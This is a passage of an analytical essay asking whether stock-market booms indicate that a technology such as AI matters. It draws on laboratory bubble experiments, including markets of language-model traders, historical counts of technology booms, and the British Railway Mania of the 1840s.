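Xiong notes that share prices tend to keep moving in the same direction for a while and then reverse over longer periods, as this theory predicts. He adds that the theory requires investors as a group to be substantially wrong, whereas under the resale theory a bubble can form even when their average belief is accurate.

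In *The Alchemy of Finance* (1987), the investor George Soros used the word **reflexivity** for a loop in which investors' beliefs change the facts those beliefs are about. One of his examples was the American conglomerate boom of the 1960s, when companies used their highly priced shares to buy cheaper businesses.

Suppose a company earns $10 million a year and has 10 million shares, which trade at $30 each. It issues 3.33 million new shares, worth $100 million, to buy another business that also earns $10 million. The combined company earns $20 million on 13.33 million shares, so earnings per share rise from $1 to $1.50. Neither business has improved, but investors who mistake the increase for growth may pay more for the shares, which makes the next purchase easier. The loop can continue only while the company keeps finding businesses that are cheaper relative to their earnings, and investors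 don't look closely at where the growth came from.

High share prices can also lead a company to build too much. Bolton, Scheinkman and Xiong showed that shareholders who hope to sell to optimists may want managers to favour projects that raise the current share price, even if those projects reduce the company's long-run value. Xiong also cites evidence that companies invest more when analysts disagree more about their earnings, which is when resale theory predicts that shares will be overpriced. So capital spending isn't always independent evidence that high share prices are justified, because those prices may have caused some of the spending.

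### When the money improves the technology

Investors who expect AI to matter can help bring that about, because developers spend some of the investment on computing power and research, which can improve their systems. In a boom in old paintings, by contrast, more money raises prices without changing the paintings.

Suppose AI has a 30% chance of becoming important if developers can spend $50 billion and a 50% chance if they can spend $500 billion. Investors who provide the larger sum raise the chance by 20 percentage points, even if they know nothing about AI and are only copying one another. Their copying is no evidence that the technology was promising to begin with, but their money buys as many chips as well-informed investors' money would. A forecast for AI that assumes heavy spending already includes this effect.

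How large the effect is depends on how much better AI gets when developers use more computing power. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI made an influential estimate in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They found that a language model's error in predicting text, $L$, fell steadily as the computing power used to train it, $C$, increased:

$$L\propto C^{-0.05}.$$

Ten times as much computing power reduces the error by about 11%, and twice as much reduces it by only about 3.4%. For comparison, Goldman Sachs, cited by Wang and Chen, projects that yearly AI capital spending will roughly double, from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031. Cheaper chips would let that money buy more computing power, but much of it will pay for serving customers instead of training. The error is also a poor measure of usefulness, because a system with a slightly lower error can complete a task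 it would otherwise fail. Still, the formula shows why developers can expect more computing power to help, and why each further improvement of the same size takes more computing power than the last.

Newer work studies reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri, Madaan and colleagues ran experiments that used more than 400,000 hours of processor time. Performance rose with computing power along an S-shaped curve and levelled off near a ceiling. They successfully predicted the results of a run that took 100,000 processor-hours from smaller runs. Some training methods had higher ceilings than others, so beyond a certain point developers gain more from a better method than from more chips.

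Better methods may themselves depend on large budgets. An earlier estimate found that improved algorithms made AI training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues could explain less than a hundredfold gain using small-scale experiments and published results. Much of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Its advantage over an older design grew with computing power. This supports the idea that investment can help bring about the progress investors expect, since some discoveries are worth much more to developers who can afford to use them at scale. However, part of the estimate relies on extrapolation, and one major design change accounts for most of the gain.

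More spending also can't immediately produce more chips or electricity. Wang and Chen describe energy as a limit on the AI build-out and cite a forecast that data centres' electricity use will roughly double between 2025 and 2030. If suppliers can't keep up, developers who spend more may just bid against each other. The chipmaker Nvidia took in $75.2 billion from data-centre customers in the first quarter of its 2027 financial year. Some of that paid for more computing power, and some went to the high margins a supplier can earn when its product is scarce. Extra spending that only raises those margins does little to improve AI.

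Even when spending improves AI, competition may pass most of the gains to customers. More investment can therefore make AI more important while making each investment less profitable.

The loop can also run in reverse. If AI shares crash, developers may find it harder to raise money, buy less computing power and make slower progress, even if investors sold for reasons unrelated to AI. Developers would keep the methods they had discovered and the chips they had bought, although the chips would lose their value within a few years.

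## Laboratory markets and copying experiments

In a laboratory market, economists know an asset's fundamental value because they invent the asset. They decide what it will pay, tell the traders, and let them buy and sell it for real money. The economists can then see immediately whether the price is too high.

### Bubbles in an asset of known value

The best-known market of this kind comes from Williams, Suchanek and Smith's *Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets* (1988). Duffy and Ünver describe the set-up in *Asset Price Bubbles and Crashes with Near-Zero-Intelligence Traders* (2003). Nine or twelve traders each started with some cash and a few shares, and could trade with one another for 15 or 30 periods of four minutes. At the end of each period, every share paid the same randomly drawn dividend.

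Porter and Smith, in *Stock Market Bubbles in the Laboratory*, give a version with 15 periods and an average dividend of 24 cents. Cash earned no interest, so the fundamental value of a share in period $t$ was simply the number of dividends left times 24 cents:

$$V_t=\$0.24\times(16-t).$$

A share was worth $3.60 in the first period and 24 cents in the last. The experimenters calculated this value before every period and showed it to everyone.

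Even so, Williams and colleagues saw a bubble and a crash in 14 of 22 experiments. Prices typically started below fundamental value and soon rose far above it. They stayed high through the middle periods while the value kept falling, then collapsed near the end. Porter and Smith report that inexperienced traders pushed prices to two or three times fundamental value. At those multiples, a share worth $1.92 in period 8 would sell for about $4 to $6. These booms lasted 10 or 11 periods, and each share changed hands five or six times on average.

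The experimenters also asked traders to forecast the next period's price. Early on, traders expected prices to rise. Their average forecast missed every jump and turning point, and caught up one period later.

The orders were more informative. Williams and colleagues related the change in price to the number of bids to buy, $B$, and offers to sell, $O$, in the period before:

$$P_t-P_{t-1}=\alpha+\beta(B_{t-1}-O_{t-1}).$$

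They found that $\alpha$ was about minus the average dividend and $\beta$ was positive. Suppose, for illustration, that each bid in excess of offers adds 2 cents to the price. With 20 more bids than offers, the price rises by 16 cents, because the bids add 40 cents and the lost dividend subtracts 24. If the gap shrinks to 5, the price falls by 14 cents. The price can therefore start falling while bids still outnumber offers. According to Porter and Smith, this equation often predicted turning points that the traders' forecasts missed, but it explained only between 4% and 63% of the variation in price changes.

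### Speculation or confusion?

People may have knowingly overpaid because they expected to resell at a higher price. Porter and Smith describe several experiments that rule out other explanations for the bubbles. Bubbles were no smaller when the dividend was fixed at 24 cents, so disagreement about dividends can't have caused them. Business executives and professional dealers who were new to the experiment did no better than students. Allowing short selling didn't significantly shrink the bubbles either.

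In another test, three graduate students read the 1988 study and then traded against six or nine people who hadn't. The students also saw the number of bids and offers in each period, and they could sell short. Against novices, they had sold all the shares they could by period 11, and the bubble continued. They then had to buy shares back to close their short positions, which kept the price above fundamental value at the end. The students stopped the bubble when their opponents had traded in one such market before. This fits the theory that informed traders with limited money can fail to correct a price.

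But some of the overpricing was probably just error. Duffy and Ünver replaced the people with simulated traders who had no strategy. Each bid or offer was a weighted average of the last period's price and a random number. These traders also produced a bubble and a crash. The price started low, and each period's trades raised the next period's price until the falling fundamental value brought it back down. This result is less surprising given that they chose random numbers that averaged more than the fundamental value. Still, it means we can't tell from the shape of the price path alone that anyone was speculating.

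Duffy and Ünver also describe a 2001 experiment by the economists Lei, Noussair and Plott in which traders couldn't resell. Bubbles became less likely but sometimes still formed. A buyer who can't resell has no speculative reason to overpay, so those high prices came from mistakes and weren't bubbles in the strict sense.

People might also be confused by an asset that loses value on a schedule, since most shares don't. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, ran 19 markets where people traded a share with a constant value of 14 units. The value stayed constant because the share paid an average dividend of 0.7, cash earned 5%, and the experimenters bought the share back for 14 at the end. The average price still typically differed from 14 by about 21 units, so confusion about falling value can't fully explain the mispricing.

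### What experience changes

Traders learn quickly when they repeat the same market. Porter and Smith give these averages for the basic design:

| Earlier markets traded in | Number of experiments | Price swing, relative to fundamental value | Length of boom, in periods | Times each share changed hands |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 19 | 1.21 | 9.2 | 5.8 |
| One | 4 | 0.75 | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| Two | 3 | 0.10 | 3.0 | 1.6 |

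The last row rests on only three experiments, but later work supports it. In large preregistered replications in 2024, Huber and colleagues found much less overpricing the second time people traded in a market, according to *Thar She Blows*, an entry in FORRT's online record of replications.

Real markets mix experienced traders with newcomers. In *Bubbles and Experience*, Dufwenberg, Lindqvist and Moore (2003) tested how many experienced traders it takes to prevent a bubble. Six people traded a share in rounds of ten periods. The share paid either nothing or 20 cents each period, so its expected value fell from $1 at the start of a round to 10 cents in the last period. After three rounds, the experimenters replaced two or four of the six traders with novices. They asked roughly thirty people at a conference to guess what happened next, and all but four predicted bubbles in both cases.

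In eight of the ten sessions, prices were closer to fundamental value in the fourth round than in the first. Even when novices replaced four of the six traders, prices were not significantly further from fundamental value than in the third round. Traders earned $8 on average, and the veterans earned about $2 more than the novices.

Dufwenberg and colleagues concluded in their working paper that bubbles "do not occur" in such markets, which is too strong. In three of the ten sessions, fourth-round prices were almost unrelated to fundamental value, and the veterans in those sessions hadn't learned to price the share well by the time the novices arrived. In the version published in 2005, they concluded only that even a minority of experienced traders makes bubbles much smaller.

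Their novices also arrived all at once, after the veterans had traded among themselves for three rounds. A later experiment, *Bubbles and Experience: An Experiment with a Steady Inflow of New Traders*, replaced a third or two-thirds of the traders each time the market was repeated, and bubbles were not significantly smaller by the third repetition. A boom that keeps attracting first-time investors looks more like this later experiment.

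Hussam, Porter and Smith (2008) concluded in *Thar She Blows* that experience ends bubbles only if market conditions stay much the same. They let people trade until prices settled near fundamental value, then gave them much more cash and made the dividends more uncertain. The bubbles came back. So investors who learned to price internet companies correctly after 2000 may still misprice AI companies, whose costs and customers are different.

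### Do people really copy?

Anderson and Holt's *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997) tested the cascade theory. The experimenters secretly picked one of two urns. Two-thirds of the balls in one urn were marked "a", and two-thirds of those in the other were marked "b". Participants took turns to draw a ball in private, put it back and publicly guess which urn it came from, and they earned money for a correct guess.

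A single draw therefore pointed to the right urn two times in three, the same accuracy as the companies' research in the earlier cascade example. Anderson and Holt found that cascades formed in most periods when the early guesses made copying rational.

Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, doubted that people were reasoning this way. In a new experiment, they found that a simple rule, "follow your own signal", explained people's choices much better than correct use of probability did. The two rules are easy to confuse because they usually lead to the same guess. They differ only when the earlier guesses contradict someone's own ball and are strong enough evidence to outweigh it.

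An outsider can learn much more from people's agreement when they follow their own draws than when they copy each other. Suppose ten people in a row guess the same urn. If they all follow the cascade theory, the odds that they are right are 4 to 1, because only the first two guesses carry any information. If they all follow their own draws, the odds are 1,024 to 1. If AI investors resemble Huck and Oechssler's participants, their agreement is better evidence than the theory implies. But nobody in the laboratory risked being fired for disagreeing with a rival, so investors may well copy more than these participants did.

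Experiments have also cast doubt on Hayek's point about tin, that prices combine what different people know. In 1988, the economists Plott and Sunder gave traders different pieces of information about an asset, and prices seemed to reflect all of it. Corgnet, Deck and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information* (2020) and did not get the same result. A price may therefore leave out much of what traders know, even in a small market designed for an experiment.

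### Markets of language models

Researchers have recently run similar markets with language models as the traders. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, used a design in which six participants forecast the price of a share that pays an average dividend of 3 per period, with an interest rate of 5%. Its fundamental value is 60. The forecasts set the price:

$$\text{price now}=\frac{\text{average forecast of the next price}+3}{1.05}.$$

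If all participants forecast a price of 60, the price is 60. If they all forecast 500, the price is 479, so optimistic forecasts nearly come true. Participants earn money for accurate forecasts and nothing if they miss by more than 7. A participant who keeps forecasting 60 while the others forecast 500 will therefore earn nothing, despite being right about the asset's value.

Human participants had produced bubbles in five of six such markets, with prices more than five times fundamental value. Saxena and colleagues tested 15 language models, each in markets of six copies of itself. Five models produced bubbles in at least some runs, and three kept the price at or very near 60. The other seven avoided bubbles, but most of their forecasts were biased.

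Saxena and colleagues also mixed six different models in one market. Only two of the six had produced bubbles on their own, but about half of the 50 mixed runs still had a bubble. Another test placed one copy of Gemini-3-Flash with five copies of a bubble-prone model. Gemini had always forecast exactly 60 among its own copies, but here it soon switched to following the trend. It earned more than the other five, and price swings became larger. In this market, a participant who can calculate the right price may still earn more by forecasting the wrong one, much as hedge funds profited from holding overpriced internet shares.

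Saxena and colleagues' participants only forecast prices. In Ouyang and Sui's *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), language models bought and sold shares in a market like the 1988 one, with a constant fundamental value of 14. Averaged over all 14 models, prices rose above fundamental value and then fell back, but results varied widely between models. Prices were typically about 10 away from fundamental value with GPT-4o Mini and almost equal to it with DeepSeek V3. Llama 3.1 70B produced one of the worst bubbles, while its successor, Llama 3.3 70B, priced the share almost perfectly.

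Ouyang and Sui also required each model to write down its plans. When the price was above 14, the plans more often described buying an overpriced share to sell to someone else later. Instructions to ride the bubble made bubbles larger, and instructions to focus on fundamental value made them smaller. These results support the resale theory only weakly. As Ouyang and Sui acknowledge, the models' training text included finance textbooks and accounts of the 1988 experiment, so the models may have been reproducing behavior described there.

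Henning and colleagues had found much calmer markets with six older models. Even with the worst model, GPT-3.5, prices stayed far closer to fundamental value than in their markets with human traders. Together, these studies suggest that whether AI traders would make markets more stable depends on which models trade, what their instructions are and who else is in the market.

### From the laboratory to AI shares

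The human experiments weaken one defence of high AI share prices, that professional investors can calculate what a company is worth and so won't overpay. People overpaid even when experimenters did the calculation for them. But the rate of 14 bubbles in 22 experiments can't be used as the probability that AI shares are overpriced, because most of the traders were beginners and had little to do except trade. Lei, Noussair and Plott found that bubbles were less likely when people who couldn't resell also had a second market to take part in.

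Laboratory markets also leave out the main difficulty with AI, which is that nobody knows what it will earn. The traders in the 1988 experiment knew the average dividend and the final date. A few experiments come closer to a real business. In *Bubbles, Crashes and Endogenous Uncertainty in Linked Asset and Product Markets*, a firm's profits from selling a product determined the dividends, and in some sessions a person ran the firm, so traders couldn't be sure how it would behave. Bubbles still formed, but nobody had to guess whether a new technology would work. That uncertainty can either enlarge a bubble or justify a high price, so an AI share that looks expensive is much harder to judge than a laboratory share worth $1.92 that sells for $5.

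Buying a laboratory share also can't change its dividends, whereas some of the money in the AI boom goes into improving the technology. And because none of the laboratory assets represents a technology that might change the economy, the experiments can't show how often booms form around technologies that matter. Researchers have to count real booms to find that out.

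## Counting booms across many technologies

Famous booms alone can't show how often booms form around technologies that matter and how often around others. Goldfarb and Kirsch (2019), in *Bubbles and Crashes*, compare relying on famous cases to choosing a racehorse's diet by looking only at what the champions ate, when the horses that finished last may have eaten the same.

Goldfarb and Kirsch therefore chose their technologies first and then looked for booms. Their list of 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970 came from research on "long waves", supposed cycles of growth lasting several decades. Economists had listed these innovations because they seemed important, whether or not anyone had speculated in them.

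### Technologies with and without booms

For each innovation, Goldfarb and Kirsch read histories and old newspapers and gathered whatever share prices they could find. They looked for a large rise and fall, allowing for how much the shares normally moved, because shares in an untested start-up routinely swing by amounts that would be remarkable for a utility. They called a boom and bust a bubble only if many novice investors had entered the market and people were telling an identifiable story about the technology's prospects.

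Goldfarb and Kirsch found a boom and bust in radio, milder ones in television and the telephone, and no speculation in insulin, despite its dramatic effect on children's health. The laser didn't have a boom and bust either. So the lack of a boom is poor evidence that a technology won't matter.

The telephone shows how much depends on definitions. In 1879 the company that owned Alexander Graham Bell's invention had trouble selling its $100 shares for even $50. It then settled a dispute with the telegraph company Western Union, and within months investors paid $600 for the last of the shares. No index of telephone shares existed for the 1880s, so Goldfarb and Kirsch built one from Boston newspapers. The price doubled from $145 in October 1881 to $296 in March 1883, and had halved by the summer of 1884.

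Judged by prices alone, that was a boom and bust. But the early share sales were private, so few novices could have taken part. Even the smaller shareholders held more than 11 shares each on average. At $100 a share, that was about three years' pay for an ordinary worker.

### What makes a boom likely

Goldfarb and Kirsch argue that four conditions make a bubble more likely. One is uncertainty about who will profit. In the early days of radio, nobody knew whether the money would come from stations, radio sets or broadcasting equipment, so investors with different theories could each find something to buy. Another is the presence of **pure-play firms**, whose success depends almost entirely on the technology. If only a large, diversified manufacturer sells a new material, nobody can speculate on the material alone.

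A good story helps because it leads many people to make similar bets at the same time. Human flight made a better story than Bakelite, the first synthetic plastic, and 127 aviation companies sold shares to the public after Charles Lindbergh flew across the Atlantic. The last condition is novice investors. Venture capitalists with less than five years in the business made 10% of all venture investments in the early 1990s and 40% in 2000.

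A technology can meet all four conditions and still turn out to be unimportant. If these conditions determine which technologies have booms, a boom is evidence of importance only to the extent that important technologies meet them more often than unimportant ones. That may well be the case, since a product that plainly works is easier to tell stories about. But a sample of innovations chosen for their importance can't show whether it is.

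Electric arc lighting shares boomed in London but not in Cleveland, where the technology's developer, Charles Brush, lit a public square in 1879. Wealthy locals with connections to Brush funded the Cleveland company, and its shares seldom traded. In London, small investors could trade cheaply and had up to two weeks to pay, so they could buy shares they couldn't afford and hope to sell them before payment was due. British electrical companies registered £9 million of authorised capital in the first five months of 1882, and share prices fell sharply in May. The two cities differed in other ways, but electric light was equally useful in both. Whether a boom forms may depend more on how easily people can buy shares than on what the technology can do.

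Part of the four-condition theory is true by definition. Goldfarb and Kirsch require novices and a story before they call something a bubble, so they were bound to find both in bubbles. The pure-play condition is also almost guaranteed to hold, because without a traded share there is no share price to rise. A better test would be to identify booms and busts from prices alone, then check whether the four conditions predict them.

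Goldfarb and Kirsch settled their framework before applying it to 30 newer technologies, including the internet, liquid crystal displays and keyhole surgery. This guards against tailoring the theory to the original 58 cases, but the definition is still circular. They don't present the conditions as a guarantee of a bubble, and they discuss technologies that met the conditions without having one.

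### Scoring AI

In 2025, Goldfarb told the magazine *Wired* that AI scored 8 on the pair's scale from 0 to 8. In 2019, when Maryland Today asked him in *Exploring Bubble Trouble* whether any bubbles were forming, he had already answered, "Certainly in machine learning."

The top score is less informative than it sounds. Goldfarb and Kirsch count experienced investors as novices if they are new to a kind of asset and overestimate how much it resembles the ones they know. Since nobody has decades of experience with companies like today's AI developers, almost any buyer could qualify. The pure-play condition is more debatable. Nvidia depends heavily on AI, but Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta have other large businesses. Goldfarb also gave the score after AI shares had soared, and warning signs are easier to see once a boom is under way.

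A high score doesn't help with timing either. In the 2019 interview, Goldfarb also called Tesla overvalued, and its shares rose more than tenfold over the next two years. Anyone who had sold the shares short would have lost heavily, even if he was right about the 2019 price.

Even if the score is right, it is a reason to expect a bubble, not to doubt that AI matters. The internet mattered, and Goldfarb says its boom met the same four conditions.

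### Why another count found more bubbles

*Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (Sorescu, Sorescu and colleagues, 2018) reports bubbles around 73% of 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000. The rate is high partly because the paper uses a looser definition of a bubble. It counts what this report calls a boom and bust, a rapid rise and later fall in the share prices of an innovation's parent firms, regardless of who was buying or what stories were circulating.

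Their method also requires parent firms with share prices. Goldfarb and Kirsch's list includes technologies that no publicly traded company was developing, which therefore could not have had a stock-market bubble. The longer period also includes the first railways and the internet.

With only 51 innovations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 83%, even if the cases were independent. The rate also depends on what counts as a major innovation. An earlier version of the study, *Two Centuries of Epochal Innovation and Stock Market Bubbles* (2014), covered only 16.

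Sorescu and colleagues found larger bubbles around more radical innovations, and around those that could support other products, as smartphones support apps. If that pattern holds more widely, the unusual size of the AI boom is some evidence of AI's importance. But bubbles were also larger when an innovation was more visible to the public, and a technology can be visible without being important. INFORMS's *A study of 175 years of stock market activity* (2018) describes visibility as awareness of the innovation, and public awareness of AI is high.

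The parent firms' shares beat the market between the start and the end of the bubble. Suppose a share rises from $100 to $300 and then falls to $150, while the market gains 20%. An investor who bought before the boom is well ahead of the market, even though one who bought at the top has lost half their money. Sorescu and colleagues take this as a sign that the innovations added value despite the bubbles. The result would be more surprising if their list had included failures as well as major innovations.

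### How often run-ups end in crashes

Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018), in *Bubbles for Fama*, started from share prices instead of technologies. They found 40 cases between 1928 and 2012 in which an American industry's shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of these cases the industry then crashed, which they defined as a fall of at least 40% from any point in the following two years.

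In an ordinary two-year period, an industry has a 14% chance of such a crash. A run-up therefore raises the odds of a crash from about 0.16 to 1.1, which is a likelihood ratio of roughly 7. Outside the United States, 53 of 107 run-ups ended in crashes, compared with a normal rate of 24%, for a ratio of about 3. Larger run-ups were more dangerous:

| Minimum rise over two years | American run-ups | Share that crashed | Run-ups elsewhere | Share that crashed |
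|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 237 | 36% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | 153 | 42% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 107 | 50% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | 74 | 53% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | 51 | 67% |

These figures are less certain than they look because the run-ups came in clusters. Of the 21 American crashes, four belonged to the boom of the late 1920s and another four to the internet boom.

Despite the high chance of a crash, the 40 American industries returned about 0% on average over the two years after a run-up, the same as the market, because gains in the industries that kept rising offset the crashes. Greenwood and colleagues conclude that Fama is mostly right that a sharp price rise does not, by itself, predict unusually low returns. But the whole market earned 10% less than safe government debt over those two years. On average, an investor would have gained nothing by moving from the booming industry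 into other shares but would have done better by moving into government debt, though with so few episodes the difference could be luck.

Even investors who correctly expected a crash would have found it hard to profit. In the 21 cases that crashed, prices first rose another 30% on average and peaked about six months after the run-up met the test. Greenwood and colleagues found that crashes were more likely when share prices had become more volatile, when the rise had accelerated, when many companies had issued new shares and when younger companies had gained the most. In the American data, sales growth didn't help distinguish the run-ups that crashed from those that didn't.

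Whole national markets seem to crash less often after a boom. PBS's *With market bubbles, what goes up doesn't always come down* describes economist William Goetzmann's study of 42 stock markets from 1900 to 2014. When a market had at least doubled within three years, it later gave back those gains only 10% of the time, and it was more likely to double again. This is a stricter test of a crash, because giving back a doubling takes a 50% fall. A national market also spreads its risk over many industries.

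All these figures are about crashes, and a crash is a poor guide to whether a technology matters. Greenwood and colleagues' 21 crashes include tobacco, restaurants and coal, none of which was a new technology. Computer software had three run-ups and was important throughout. Its shares gained another 128% in the two years after the first, in 1978, and 42% after the second, in 1992, but lost 36% after the third, in 1999.

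In *Pop! Goes the Bubble*, Krugman (2026) interpreted the November 2026 fall in AI shares as the end of a bubble, though he was less confident than when he diagnosed the American housing bubble twenty years earlier. Large falls are common after very large rises, so this fall alone should hardly change anyone's view of AI's importance.

### What investors pay for in a boom

In *Bubbles and the Value of Innovation*, Haddad, Ho and Loualiche (2022) studied how investors value new inventions during booms. They estimated the value of more than a million American patents from the change in the owner's share price over the three days after each patent was issued. They identified bubbles with Greenwood and colleagues' price test, so some of the price rises they counted as bubbles may have been justified.

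Investors valued a patent about 30% more highly during a bubble than at other times, and valued a company's patents from a single year, taken together, 40% to 50% more highly. Profits over the next five years showed no matching improvement. Better inventions alone therefore don't easily explain the higher valuations, though five years may be too short to judge an invention that takes a decade to become profitable.

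Investors could still tell good patents from bad ones, since the patents that later inventors cited most often got an even larger boost during bubbles. So prices in a boom may correctly reflect which AI companies have the better technology and still be too high for what it will earn.

Investors also overlooked competition. Normally, when one company innovates, its rivals lose sales and market value. During bubbles, the rivals still lost sales, but their market value barely fell. Haddad and colleagues explain this with a model in which investors agree about the industry's total value but disagree about which companies will win. Each company's shares end up with the investors most optimistic about it, who don't see a rival's invention as a threat.

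Suppose four companies are competing for a market that will be worth $100 billion to a single winner. If each has a 25% chance of winning, each is worth $25 billion, or $100 billion in total. But if each company's shareholders put its chance at 50%, each sells for $50 billion. The four together then sell for $200 billion, twice what they are worth, even though every investor is right about how much the technology will earn.

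Booms also change which companies get money. In *Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation* (2013), the economists Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf compared start-ups that first got venture capital in hot markets, when investors were funding many companies, with those that first got it in quieter times. The hot-market start-ups were more likely to go bankrupt. But those that went public were worth more on their first day of trading and had more patents, which other inventors cited more often.

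Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's results fit the idea that investors take bigger gambles when money is plentiful better than the idea that they merely become careless. We wouldn't expect carelessness alone to make the successes better than usual. Suppose investors fund ten start-ups in a quiet market, and four succeed and are worth $100 million each. In a hot market they fund ten, and two succeed and are worth $300 million each. The hot market produces more failures (eight rather than six) but also more value ($600 million rather than $400 million). Many failures among AI start-ups would therefore be weak evidence that AI doesn't matter.

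### The missing count

These samples measure different things, and none gives a complete likelihood ratio for importance.

| Sample | Result | What it says about the likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Goldfarb and Kirsch: 58 major innovations | Some had bubbles and some didn't | Important technologies don't always have booms |
| Sorescu and colleagues: 51 major innovations | 73% had a boom and bust | For importance, the ratio is 73% divided by an unknown rate |
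| Greenwood and colleagues: 40 American industry run-ups | 53% crashed, against a normal 14% | For a crash, the ratio is about 7; nothing on importance |
| Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf: venture-backed start-ups | More bankruptcies in hot markets, but better successes | For one start-up's survival, the ratio is below 1 |
| Haddad and colleagues: over a million patents | Higher values without higher profits | Points to overpricing, but gives no ratio; nothing on importance |

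The rate of booms among unimportant technologies is unknown. If it is 10%, then Sorescu and colleagues' figure of 73% for important technologies means booms are 7.3 times as common among important technologies as among unimportant ones, and a boom raises a technology's chance of being important from 20% to 65%. If every unimportant technology had a boom, the ratio would be 0.73, and a boom would lower that chance from 20% to 15%.

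The rate also depends on which technologies we count. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 inventions turn out to be important, and that 7 of those have booms, as do 10 of the 990 unimportant ones. Booms are then about 69 times as common among the important inventions. Now suppose we count only the 30 inventions that experts thought promising, and that these include all the important ones and all the ones with booms. Half of the 20 unimportant inventions on this list have booms, so booms are only 1.4 times as common among the important ones.

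On both lists, 7 of the 17 booms (41%) were around important inventions. Combining the shorter list's 33% starting chance of importance with the longer list's ratio of 69 would wrongly give a 97% chance that an invention with a boom is important. AI was already a promising technology before its boom, so the smaller ratio is the relevant one for anyone who starts from that knowledge.

Goldfarb and Kirsch's list includes a few disappointments. It runs from vulcanised rubber to the hovercraft, according to Robert H. Smith School of Business' *New Book Identifies Four-Factor Model for Predicting Next Crash* (2019), and the hovercraft never became a common way to travel. But these cases are too few to give a reliable rate, and the list includes only technologies that looked important to economists.

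To measure the missing rate, a researcher would need a list made before the outcomes were known, such as the inventions that engineering magazines of 1960 expected to change the world. The researcher could then check which had booms and which went on to matter. Even this would probably miss some booms around technologies that failed, because companies that disappear early leave fewer records. Booms would then look like better evidence of importance than they are.

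## Railways, radio and the internet: lasting technologies, losing investors

Investors can lose most of their money on a technology that changes the world, as happened with British railways in the 1840s, American radio in the 1920s and the internet in the 1990s. Because all three technologies succeeded, they aren't evidence of how often booms form around technologies that fail, but they do show where investors' money went.

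### The British Railway Mania

By 1843 railways linked most of England's large cities, and many observers thought the network was nearly complete. Then good harvests and low interest rates left people with money to invest, just as the existing railways were raising their dividends. In 1846 alone Parliament approved 4,538 miles of new line, when Britain had about 2,400 miles in service.

Promoters promised that a new line would cost about £20,000 a mile to build and take in £2,000 a mile each year, according to the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko in *The Railway Mania* (2012). In *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010), he calculated that meeting investors' hopes would have required total railway revenue to rise from £6 million in 1845 to £60 million by the early 1850s, about as much as the national government collected in taxes. Railway revenue in 1852 was £15 million.

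British railway investment peaked in 1847 at £44 million, or 7.3% of GDP. By Odlyzko's figures, it averaged 3.9% of GDP from 1845 to 1852. That is slightly more than the 3.63% that Van Nieuwerburgh projects for American AI investment from 2025 to 2032, so a boom this large relative to the economy has happened before.

Nearly all the money came from private individuals, and *Deriving the railway mania* (Campbell, 2013) argues that the way they paid made the boom bigger. Buyers put down a small deposit, typically 10%, and owed the rest in instalments as construction went on. If a £50 share required a £5 deposit and its full value rose to £55, the £5 gain doubled the buyer's money. When the companies later called for the remaining payments, share prices came under downward pressure.

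An index of railway shares fell 64%, from 167.9 in July 1845 to 60.5 in October 1849. The novelist Charlotte Brontë owned shares that had been issued at £50 and had once reached £120. By the end of 1849 they were worth £20.

Construction spending peaked two years after share prices did, and in 1849 it was still higher than in any year before 1846. Odlyzko explains that investors continued reluctantly, because only a finished line would earn anything. Heavy spending can therefore last long after investors have lost confidence. If AI companies keep building after their share prices fall, that alone won't show that the fall was unjustified.

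Several moderate errors were enough to ruin the returns. On the new lines, construction cost about 50% more than projected, revenue was 30% to 40% lower, and running costs took half of revenue instead of 40%. Put together, these give roughly the following:

| Per mile of new line | Promised | Actual |
|---|---:|---:|
| Construction cost | £20,000 | £30,000 |
| Yearly revenue | £2,000 | £1,300 |
| Running costs | £800 | £650 |
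| Yearly profit | £1,200 | £650 |
| Return on construction cost | 6.0% | 2.2% |

Any one of these errors would have left investors a return of about 4% or 5%, but together they left less than the roughly 3% available from government bonds.

By 1852 Britain had 7,336 miles of railway, three times as much as in 1845. Passengers and businesses that shipped goods gained most. Almost all investors who had lent to the railways or held preference shares, which paid a fixed dividend before ordinary shareholders got anything, did well. So did the owners of smaller lines who had sold them to larger companies at high prices. In 1855 *The Economist* wrote that the railways were mechanically an honour to the country but that "commercially, they are great failures".

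### Were the railway investors irrational?

Odlyzko thinks investors could have seen the disaster coming by mid-1846 with ordinary arithmetic. They were counting on a tenfold rise in revenue within about six years, in an economy that grew slowly. In October 1846 the science writer Dionysius Lardner published a survey showing that the industry as a whole would make little profit, and investors ignored it. Most other critics worried about whether Britain could find the money and labour to build the lines, and many of them assumed the lines would be profitable once they opened.

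*Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012) examines the lists of subscribers that companies had to give Parliament. Clergymen and women supplied 1.2% of the capital, merchants supplied 30.7%, and the top 4% of investors put up half. This evidence makes it hard to blame the boom on clergymen, widows and other people who knew nothing about business, as a popular explanation does. Goldfarb and Kirsch treat such novices as an essential part of a bubble. However, subscribers could sell their shares, so the people who owned them at the worst moment may have been less experienced.

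It doesn't contradict Odlyzko, though, who never claimed that only fools took part. The investors he discusses include Charles Darwin and John Stuart Mill.

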